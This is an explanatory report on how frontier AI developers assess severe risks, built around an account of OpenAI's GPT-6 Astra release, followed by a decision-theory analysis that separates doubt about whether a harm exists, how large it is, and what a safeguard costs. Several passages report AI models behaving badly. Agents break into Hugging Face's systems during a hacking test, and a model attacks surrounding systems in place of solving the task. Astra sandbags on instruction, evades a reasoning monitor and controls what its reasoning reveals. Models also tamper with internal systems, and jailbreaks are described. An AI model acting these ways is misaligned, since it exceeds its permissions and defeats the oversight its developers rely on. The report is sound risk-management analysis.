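# Telling unknown harms apart from unknown tradeoffs in frontier AI risk assessment

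## How AI developers assess severe risks

In frontier AI risk assessment, a developer tries to find out whether a new AI model could cause or enable a disaster, and decides what to do about it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks by itself. These abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed one by one, so the developer has to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do.

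In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether work on an unfinished model called Astra could safely continue, whether to release it, and to whom. A few days of internal tests had shown a large advance in the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest level it defines. It released Astra on 3 September. Over those four weeks, OpenAI went through a sequence of steps that most large developers follow in some form.

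### Harm pathways and tests

Developers begin by writing down harm pathways, which are causal routes from a model's abilities or behaviour to a severe harm. They call this threat modelling. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harms to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The company looks for harm pathways in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over a model.

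In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described two ways the model could cause severe harm. Criminals or hostile states might use it to attack well-defended systems, or it might take damaging actions that nobody had authorised, without a malicious user involved. OpenAI had new reason to worry about the second risk because other AI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was putting them through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards while it tightened security.

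OpenAI examined the misuse route in more detail in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card describes how a developer trained and tested a model. OpenAI's staff considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. For each, they asked how much expertise, time, money and effort Astra would save an attacker.

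Developers then run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. But in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in through a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

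The slowest tests were the most informative. In a laboratory, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra needed 12 more hours to get past the public version's protections. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

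Evaluations can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A model may already know the answers, as with ExploitBench. Testers may also fail to find the right instructions or tools, or not give the model enough time, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. A model can also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The monitor had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of what Astra can do when instructed, but it does not indicate that Astra held back in the cyber tests, where it performed well enough to cause alarm.

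### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger protections. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets two for each area. If a model reaches "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful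 attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's two striking successes in OpenAI's own laboratory also may not amount to the "many" systems in the definition. OpenAI weighed this mixed evidence and chose the more cautious label.

The biology results show more clearly how test scores lead to a rating. One evaluation has 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. A score of about 31% beat roughly four in five of the 36 human virologists who tried it. OpenAI used that figure as its reference score, and Astra scored 56%. On another test, about errors in laboratory protocols, the reference score was 54% and Astra scored 41%. Astra exceeded the reference score on three of four such tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI placed Astra below High in the third area it tracks, the ability to speed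 up AI research.

Developers commonly take precautions before they are sure that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI did so with Astra from 7 August, more than three weeks before it was convinced that the model had crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had reached a threshold.

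### Safeguards and the risk they leave

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, including delay. OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, including "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get past this training. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content and can block an answer. Separate software monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

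OpenAI tested the protections too. With the break-in at Hugging Face in mind, it gave its models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately included surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a later addition to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that a model that never fails such tests is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. The company's automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with attacks, and it patched against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

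Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Security staff often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before they know how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with the ordinary safeguards on, and 92% with the looser restrictions for vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk. OpenAI accepts it if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a qualitative test. On 1 September the company judged that they did, and it was fairly open about their weaknesses. The software that monitors for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model and may intervene too late. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI added that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

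Some other developers, according to Bengio and colleagues, instead assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that standard, a model can become more acceptable merely because a competitor has released a similar one.

Developers may also present their reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is broader than a system card and contains the developer's overall judgement of the danger from its models and of the protections it relies on.

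### Who decides and who checks

At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to go ahead, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

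OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

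Outside groups supply evidence, but the company makes the decision. Besides Irregular and the jailbreak testers, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined Astra before release. It concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it had little time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model evades monitoring in practice. The United States also has a voluntary federal review. The government has not published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

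### Frameworks and the laws behind them

OpenAI wrote the thresholds it applied to Astra. They are part of a frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

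The twelve policies differ more than their shared name suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. They also change quickly. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's policy had moved from version 2.2 to 3.0.

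The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models. One way to comply is to sign and follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes measurable risk tiers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also requires them to report certain safety incidents and protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act also requires a published safety protocol and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS.

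These laws let companies decide much of the substance. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets the developer choose them. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept the older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

### How well the frameworks work

In the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of developers' risk frameworks uncertain. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the closest thing the field has to a common scientific assessment. They say a framework can be useful for certain risks with a credible pathway to harm. But most of the frameworks are recent, companies disclose little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised outside audits.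 An earlier study of AI companies' voluntary commitments found that they had kept some much better than others. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In July, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, also found that some of the newer versions still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has authority to decide.

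Bengio and colleagues note that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power work with explicit quantitative limits on risk, while frontier AI developers typically do not. xAI and Magic do set numerical limits, but on benchmark scores, which measure ability rather than risk. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths describes the severity of an outcome but does not limit its probability. Developers typically lack limits on risk partly because researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so a developer that adopted a numerical limit would struggle to show that it had met it.

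Established standards also follow a different order of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the stages. An organisation first fixes its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, compares the estimate with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. Safety standards define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but a capability threshold includes neither. When Astra crossed one, OpenAI learned that it needed stronger safeguards, but it still had to judge how likely a severe attack would be with those safeguards in place.

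## Three questions: does the harm exist, how large is it, and what does preventing it cost

A developer deciding on a safeguard can be unsure whether the model can cause a severe harm at all, how much harm to expect if it can, and what would be lost by preventing it. OpenAI faced all three uncertainties with Astra. The model's scores on biology tests didn't settle whether it could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. In cybersecurity, the company had watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system, so it mostly had to judge how much damage attackers would do with such help and how much legitimate security work its safeguards would block.

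### The definitions and the formula

Existence uncertainty means not knowing whether a harm pathway is real for a given model. A pathway is a chain of steps, and it fails if any step is impossible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from initial hazard to resulting harm for six commonly discussed risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. In the virus case, a beginner would need sound instructions and enough laboratory skill. If beginners fail at the lab work even with Astra's advice, the pathway is not real, however good the instructions are.

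Size uncertainty means not knowing how likely or severe the harm is, given that the pathway is real, or how much of it will remain after safeguards. Cost uncertainty means not knowing what is lost through a safeguard, restriction or delay, and who loses it. The developer may lose sales, and a vaccine researcher loses help when the model refuses their questions.

All three fit into one expression:

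net value of a safeguard = q × S × r − C

Here q is the probability that the harm pathway is real, S is the expected loss if it is, r is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and C is the safeguard's cost. Suppose a developer estimates q at 10%, S at $2 billion, r at 60% and C at $50 million. On those estimates, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $120 million, which is $70 million more than it costs. Existence uncertainty is doubt about q, size uncertainty is doubt about S or r, and cost uncertainty is doubt about C.

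S already has a probability inside it, which makes it easy to confuse with q. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a simple model from insurance that helps to separate them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss up to time t is the sum of the individual losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. S, the expected loss per year, is the expected number of catastrophes in a year times the average loss from each, provided the size of the losses does not depend on how many there are. If a certain kind of attack happens once in 50 years on average and does $3 billion of damage, S is $60 million a year. A developer that knew both figures would have no uncertainty left about the size of the harm, though it still could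 not say whether the attack would happen this year. If the pathway is not real, the average rate is zero, so q is the probability that the rate is above zero.

An unknown harm is a possible harm whose q is in doubt. In an unknown tradeoff, the developer accepts that the harm is real, so q is near 1, but doubt about S, r or C leaves it unclear whether prevention is worth the cost. When q and C are both in doubt, the harm still counts as unknown, because there may be no harm to weigh against the cost. Someone who cares only about expected cost may object that it hardly matters whether q or S is in doubt, because the formula multiplies them.

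### Unsettled names

These labels are working terms, because the field has no settled names for the three uncertainties and existing vocabularies divide the subject differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that international standards have separate words for a hazard, the event it can lead to, the consequences of that event, and the controls that reduce the risk. These words name the parts of a pathway, and any of those parts may be uncertain.

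The standards also treat cost differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, for better or worse, so an expensive product delay could count as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only harm.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) separates uncertainty about what effects frontier models will have from uncertainty about how likely those effects are. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, adds the cost of prevention by setting the uncertain harms of AI against the uncertain benefits that regulation might impede. In the interview study *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, one interviewee raised the question of existence almost by itself, listing "is something carcinogenic or not?" separately from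 scientific and statistical uncertainty.

The word "unknown" has another meaning in some industries. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, reports that petroleum companies call a risk "Unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if some employee knew about it. The risk becomes "Known" once the company has documented it and management has either signed off on it or made a plan to reduce it. A risk could therefore be Known in this sense even if nobody could say whether it was real.

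### Four older distinctions

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty that people in this area cite most often. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to have such a group. In Knight's example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can estimate the result, and even how far to trust that estimate, but has too few similar decisions to work out the odds. Knight allowed for every gradation between the extremes.

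The virus question and the question of how much damage attackers would do with Astra both count as uncertainty by this test, because nobody has long records of either, although the first concerns whether a harm exists and the second concerns its size. A question about existence can also count as risk. Suppose a developer had studied a hundred earlier models with similar test scores and found that ten of them could guide a beginner. It could then set q at 10% from those records, which Knight would call a risk, but it still wouldn't know whether the new model was one of the dangerous ones.

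Knight conceded that whether the odds are measurable makes no practical difference to a single, isolated decision. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser goes further and argues that policymakers should use the best probabilities they have, even poor ones. That would make Knight's distinction irrelevant in practice, but a developer following Roser's advice would still need separate estimates of q, S, r and C.

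Andy Stirling's *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) sorts incomplete knowledge by how confident people are about the possible outcomes and their probabilities. "Risk" means confidence about both. "Uncertainty" means confidence about the outcomes without a firm basis for the probabilities. "Ambiguity" means that people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm, and it can persist after the outcomes have occurred. Much of the dispute over genetically modified crops was of this kind, as some people worried about human health and others about rural livelihoods or the control of intellectual property. "Ignorance" means confidence about neither outcomes nor probabilities, and it includes harms that nobody foresaw.

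Stirling's two lines do not match q and S, because a missing probability could be either q or the yearly chance of an attack, which is part of S. Ambiguity raises a separate difficulty, because the formula needs S and C on a common scale. People who disagree about how to weigh delayed vaccine research against a small chance of an epidemic disagree about that scale, and testing the model will not settle their disagreement.

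A harm can also be certain to exist but very hard to measure. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Few people doubt that producing energy does some harm, yet the results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. In the formula, q was close to 1 but S was highly uncertain.

Engineers distinguish chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20. With standard deviations of 10 and 4, the structure has a 0.27% chance of failing. More data will not remove the variation in strength and load. But the engineer may also have the average strength wrong, and if it were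 really 40, the same calculation would give a failure probability of about 3%. Uncertainty about the average is epistemic, and measurement can reduce it. Li and colleagues warn that blending the two kinds of uncertainty can bias an analysis. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, so aleatory uncertainty can become epistemic when someone invents a better test.

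We don't know whether Astra can guide a beginner or how many honest users a filter blocks, and both doubts come from lack of knowledge rather than chance. The engineers' distinction therefore puts the questions of existence and cost in the same category. It splits S between the two categories, because chance decides whether an attack comes this year, while the developer might be able to learn the average rate of attacks.

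The last of these distinctions is the most famous. In *Known and Unknown*, the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld describes "known unknowns" as gaps in knowledge that people are aware of, and "unknown unknowns" as gaps they are not aware of. He first used the phrases in public in 2002, after a journalist cited reports suggesting there was no link between Saddam Hussein's regime and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. The question there was whether a link existed. The book's own example of a known unknown, the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, is a question of size. Both are known unknowns, and so is every unknown harm, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can doubt that it exists.

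### Hard cases

Whether a severe harm exists depends on the cut-off for "severe". Suppose tests show that a model can help criminals do $200 million of damage in a single attack, and nobody knows whether it could help them do more. Under OpenAI's cut-off of $1 billion, it is uncertain whether the model can cause a severe harm. If the cut-off were $100 million, the severe harm would certainly exist, and only its size would be uncertain. A claim that a severe harm does or does not exist therefore means little without the cut-off.

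The distinction is clearest when a pathway has a step that people either can or cannot complete, like the laboratory work in the virus case. Losses from online fraud range continuously from a few dollars to many millions, so asking whether the harm exists is less useful, and a developer may as well start by estimating its size.

Another hard case is a safeguard that may not work. This doubt belongs under size rather than cost, because the developer incurs C whether or not the safeguard works, while the safeguard's effectiveness changes the remaining loss through r. Effectiveness is also hard to measure. Astra refused most of the jailbreaks in one test, but r could be far lower than that refusal rate if attackers keep trying until one succeeds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for frontier AI are recent and that some have no sustained record in real use.

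A developer also has to estimate r on the assumption that the pathway is real. For example, if the feared harm is that a model deceives its developer, good results from monitoring honest models are weak evidence about r, because a deceptive model might evade the monitor.

Safeguards can also cause harm. If security staff cannot get Astra to prove that a flaw is exploitable, they may fix it too late, and an attacker who never used Astra may get in. That loss is outside the pathway the safeguard was meant to block, so it counts toward C. The developer then has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do, so uncertainty about cost can include an unknown harm. If a safeguard worsens the harm it targets, r is negative.

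The formula can't be applied to a pathway that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have already happened. Knight used "uncertainty" for events that people could list but not assign odds to. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with frontier AI the list itself is incomplete, and people can assign a probability only to something they can describe. An unimagined pathway therefore has no q to estimate, and it becomes an unknown harm once somebody describes it.

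Carpenter and colleagues want organisations to do this deliberately. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate their probabilities and losses. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims.

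A developer can also roughly estimate the probability that it has missed something important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is a judgement about the whole list of pathways. Such a judgement might support a general precaution, like releasing a model in stages, but it gives no estimate of S or r for any particular safeguard.

### Sorting statements from risk reports

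Other headings in the same report, which concern misalignment, show how the three questions appear in practice. A model is misaligned when it has aims or behaviors that its developer did not intend. The list below also includes a result from OpenAI and a change of rating by Anthropic.

1. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." This is about existence. It gives a low q to a problem that Anthropic has not detected.

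2. "Expected harm from known misalignment is low." This is mainly about size. The word "known" concedes that the misbehaviour is real, although it does not concede that the misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

3. "Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated." This is also about size, but through r. It supposes that the misalignment is there and asks whether safeguards would stop the harm.

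4. Astra completed far fewer legitimate security tasks with its ordinary safeguards on than with the looser restrictions for vetted users. This is about cost. OpenAI measured how often the safeguards got in the way, which leaves open how much each failure would cost the people who needed the work done.

5. "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low." Misalignment is context-dependent if it appears only in certain situations. This statement expresses existence and size at once, because expected harm is already a product of the two. It could be true because such misalignment probably does not exist, or because it probably does exist and would do little damage.

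6. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). This also combines existence and size. The incidents may have made Anthropic surer that the pathway is real, or they may have led it to expect more damage from a pathway it had already accepted. Nobody can work out from the new rating alone which estimate changed.

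## Why separate the questions if expected cost combines them

A developer that cares only about expected cost might say that sorting its doubts into three kinds is wasted effort. The argument has two premises:

1. A rational choice depends only on the expected outcomes of the options.
2. Doubts about existence, size and cost all enter the expectation, because the net value of a safeguard is one number calculated from all of them.

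On this view, two decisions with the same expected costs call for the same choice whatever the doubt is about, so separating the questions changes nothing.

The arithmetic in the second premise is correct if the developer can put a probability on each doubt. Many people reject the first premise. But even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the developer usually has a third option besides installing the safeguard or doing without it. It can find out more before deciding, and what it should find out depends on which question is open.

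### Three cases with the same expected cost

In each of three invented cases, a safeguard would prevent the whole loss from a harm pathway. All amounts are in millions of dollars. In case A, the developer doesn't know whether the pathway is real. It puts the chance at 1%, and the loss would be 1,000 if it is real. In case B, the pathway is real, but the loss is equally likely to be 0 or 20, perhaps because other defences might absorb all the damage. The safeguard costs 12 in cases A and B. In case C, the pathway is real and the loss is 10, but the safeguard is equally likely to cost 2 or 22.

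In all three cases, the expected loss is 10 (1% of 1,000, 50% of 20, and 100% of 10) and the expected cost of the safeguard is 12. A developer that goes by expected cost and has to decide today should not install it in any of them.

Now suppose the developer could learn the truth before deciding. The value of perfect information is how much that would lower its expected cost.

- In A, there is a 99% chance that the developer learns that the harm isn't real and spends nothing. There is a 1% chance that it learns the harm is real and installs the safeguard for 12. Its expected cost falls from 10 to 0.12, so the information is worth 9.88.
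- In B, it learns either that the loss is 0 and spends nothing, or that the loss is 20 and pays 12 to prevent it. Its expected cost falls to 6, so the information is worth 4.
- In C, it learns either that the safeguard costs 2 and installs it, or that the safeguard costs 22 and accepts the loss of 10. Its expected cost again falls to 6, and the information is worth 4.

| Case | What is unknown | Expected cost, deciding now | Expected cost, learning first | Value of perfect information | Study that would supply it |
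|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the harm exists | 10 | 0.12 | 9.88 | A test of whether the pathway works |
| B | How large the harm is | 10 | 6 | 4 | A measurement of the damage |
| C | What the safeguard costs | 10 | 6 | 4 | A trial of the safeguard |

A study with a price of 5 would be worth buying in case A but not in B or C. The wrong study would have no value. In case A, for example, a trial of the safeguard would only confirm the cost of 12 that the developer already knows.

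Cases B and C have the same distribution of net gains, not just the same average. In both, installing the safeguard is equally likely to leave the developer 8 better off or 12 worse off. Nobody could therefore tell from the distribution whether to measure the damage or try out the safeguard.

The example is less useful for separating questions of existence from questions of size. Information is worth more in A than in B because the possible loss in A is rarer and larger. Information in A would be worth just as much if the pathway were certainly real and had a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A is a question of existence because of the kind of evidence that would answer it, such as a trial of whether beginners can complete the laboratory work.

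Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test in case A detects a real pathway 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no pathway. About six in seven alarms would be false, but the developer should still install the safeguard after every alarm, because an alarm raises the chance that the harm is real from 1% to about 14%. The developer's expected cost would be 0.69 for safeguards and 2 for real harms that the test missed, so this rather poor test is worth 7.31.

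### What makes a study worth doing

This way of valuing evidence long predates frontier AI. The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009), written to advise the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets out the method. An analyst identifies the best choice on present knowledge and asks how each possible finding would change it. The analyst then weights each improvement by its probability, counting zero for any finding that would leave the choice unchanged. If the loss in case B were either 14 or 20, the developer would pay 12 for the safeguard either way, so a study of the loss would have no value for that decision.

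Scientists tend to value a study for what it adds to knowledge, which can give a very different ranking. The committee imagined a decision on whether to ban an old technology. A small survey of how many businesses still use it could be worth more than a large, scientifically important study of its health risk, because the number of businesses affects both the harm the technology does and the cost of banning it.

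*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, uses a standard closer to the scientists'. It judges an evaluation by how much it reveals about the risk it is meant to assess, and rates tests poorly if models already score near the maximum or if the tests are too hard to show progress. This standard is sensible, but a test can meet it and still be useless to a developer that would install the safeguard whatever the result.

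Formal calculations of this kind are rare even at environmental agencies. The National Academies committee pointed out that they require the analyst to know how the decision-maker would react to each finding, which is seldom realistic, and to have probabilities that often don't exist. For most decisions, it recommended a looser version in which someone writes down what a study might find, what the decision-maker would then do differently, and how much better the result would be. The committee would also count the harm that might happen while waiting for the study. A developer can reduce that harm by taking precautions while it investigates, as OpenAI did with Astra.

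### When nobody can defend a probability

So far the developer has had a probability. In case A, the safeguard breaks even at 1.2%, since 1.2% of the 1,000 loss is 12, which is what the safeguard costs. If well-informed people could defend any figure from 0.1% to 5%, the expected loss would be anywhere from 1 to 50, and the expected-cost rule would give no answer. This problem is especially likely when the doubt is about whether a harm exists, because a new harm pathway has no track record.

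The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described the difficulty in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). The leading school of statistics at the time held that in many cases no numerical probability can be justified, which is different from saying that the probability is zero or that every possibility is equally likely. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed minimax for such cases, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

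Under minimax, the developer installs the safeguard in A and B but not in C. The worst result in A is 12 with the safeguard and 1,000 without it. In B the worst results are 12 with it and 20 without it, and in C they are 22 and 10. Minimax therefore leads to opposite choices in B and C, even though the two cases offer the same gamble on net gain.

Under another rule, minimax regret, the developer compares each result with the best it could have done had it known the truth, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This leads it to install the safeguard in A only.

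Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic to be a general rule. Wald himself had shown that, under weak conditions, it leads to the same choice as assuming the least favourable probabilities. Jeffrey still felt that maximum caution was sometimes right, but admitted that nobody had a good account of when. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has offered a partial account. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Regulators should still look for the least expensive way to achieve that margin, but they don't first have to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

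Someone who agrees with Dominic Roser that policymakers should use even poor probabilities will reject all this and keep the first premise. But they would still need to know which figure is in doubt to decide what to study first.

### Different rules of proof

Regulators often apply different rules to harms that may not exist and harms that everybody accepts. The best-known rule for doubtful harms is the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is settled. The British version has two conditions, according to a 2020 guidance note from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind government proposals. There must be good reason to believe that harm may occur, and the consequences or likelihoods must be too uncertain for anyone to assess the risk confidently enough to guide a decision.

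The RPC ranks the kinds of good reason, starting with evidence of the actual harm, then evidence of harm from something similar, then a strong theoretical argument, which may be all there is in a very new field. Weak evidence alone doesn't justify precaution. Officials should try to reduce the uncertainty first, and review the decision when they learn more. The second condition covers doubt about how large a harm is as well as whether it exists, so the principle isn't limited to unknown harms, though a purely theoretical harm can qualify.

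Other versions of the principle call for precautions above some threshold probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), discussing whether to protect AI systems that might be sentient, objects that nobody can apply such a principle with confidence if they can't say with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on. A probability threshold therefore fails in the same cases as expected cost. The British test avoids some of this problem by requiring good reason instead of a number, though people can also disagree about what counts as a good reason.

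Once a harm is accepted as real, the usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, under which a measure should go ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. British workplace law is stricter, requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees as grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as plainly not.

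Between those extremes the regulator has no formula, although it allows cost to exceed benefit by more when the risk is larger. An employer would struggle to argue that an expected cost of 12 is grossly disproportionate to an expected benefit of 10. It would therefore probably have to install the safeguard in cases B and C, even though comparing expected costs favors leaving it out.

A defender of expected cost can partly account for this by counting each dollar of harm as, say, $1.50, which raises the expected benefit to 15 and makes the safeguard worth installing. But weighting harm more heavily does not determine who has to supply the evidence. Under ALARP, the employer must install the measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

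People disagree about where that burden should fall in AI, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous, and warns that success on a test of a dangerous ability isn't proof. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do. The burden could decide the outcome in case A, because with a 1% chance that the harm is real, critics couldn't prove that it exists and the developer might be unable to prove that it doesn't.

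### Who decides the facts and who decides the tradeoff

Another reason to separate the questions is that different people may have the right to answer them. A virologist can judge whether beginners could follow a model's instructions, but has no special authority to decide how much delay to vaccine research the public should accept.

US regulators argued over this division in the 1970s and early 1980s, in cases involving saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of whether to move the scientific work out of the agencies that wrote the rules. The National Research Council's resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separated risk management from risk assessment, which uses the facts to describe the danger. Risk management weighs that danger against engineering, economic, social and political concerns and chooses what to do.

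The committee broke risk assessment into four steps. In the first, hazard identification, assessors determine whether a chemical causes a particular health effect, which is almost exactly the question of existence. They then work out how the probability of the effect changes with the dose, estimate how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and describe the overall risk. Cost comes in only when managers choose between policies.

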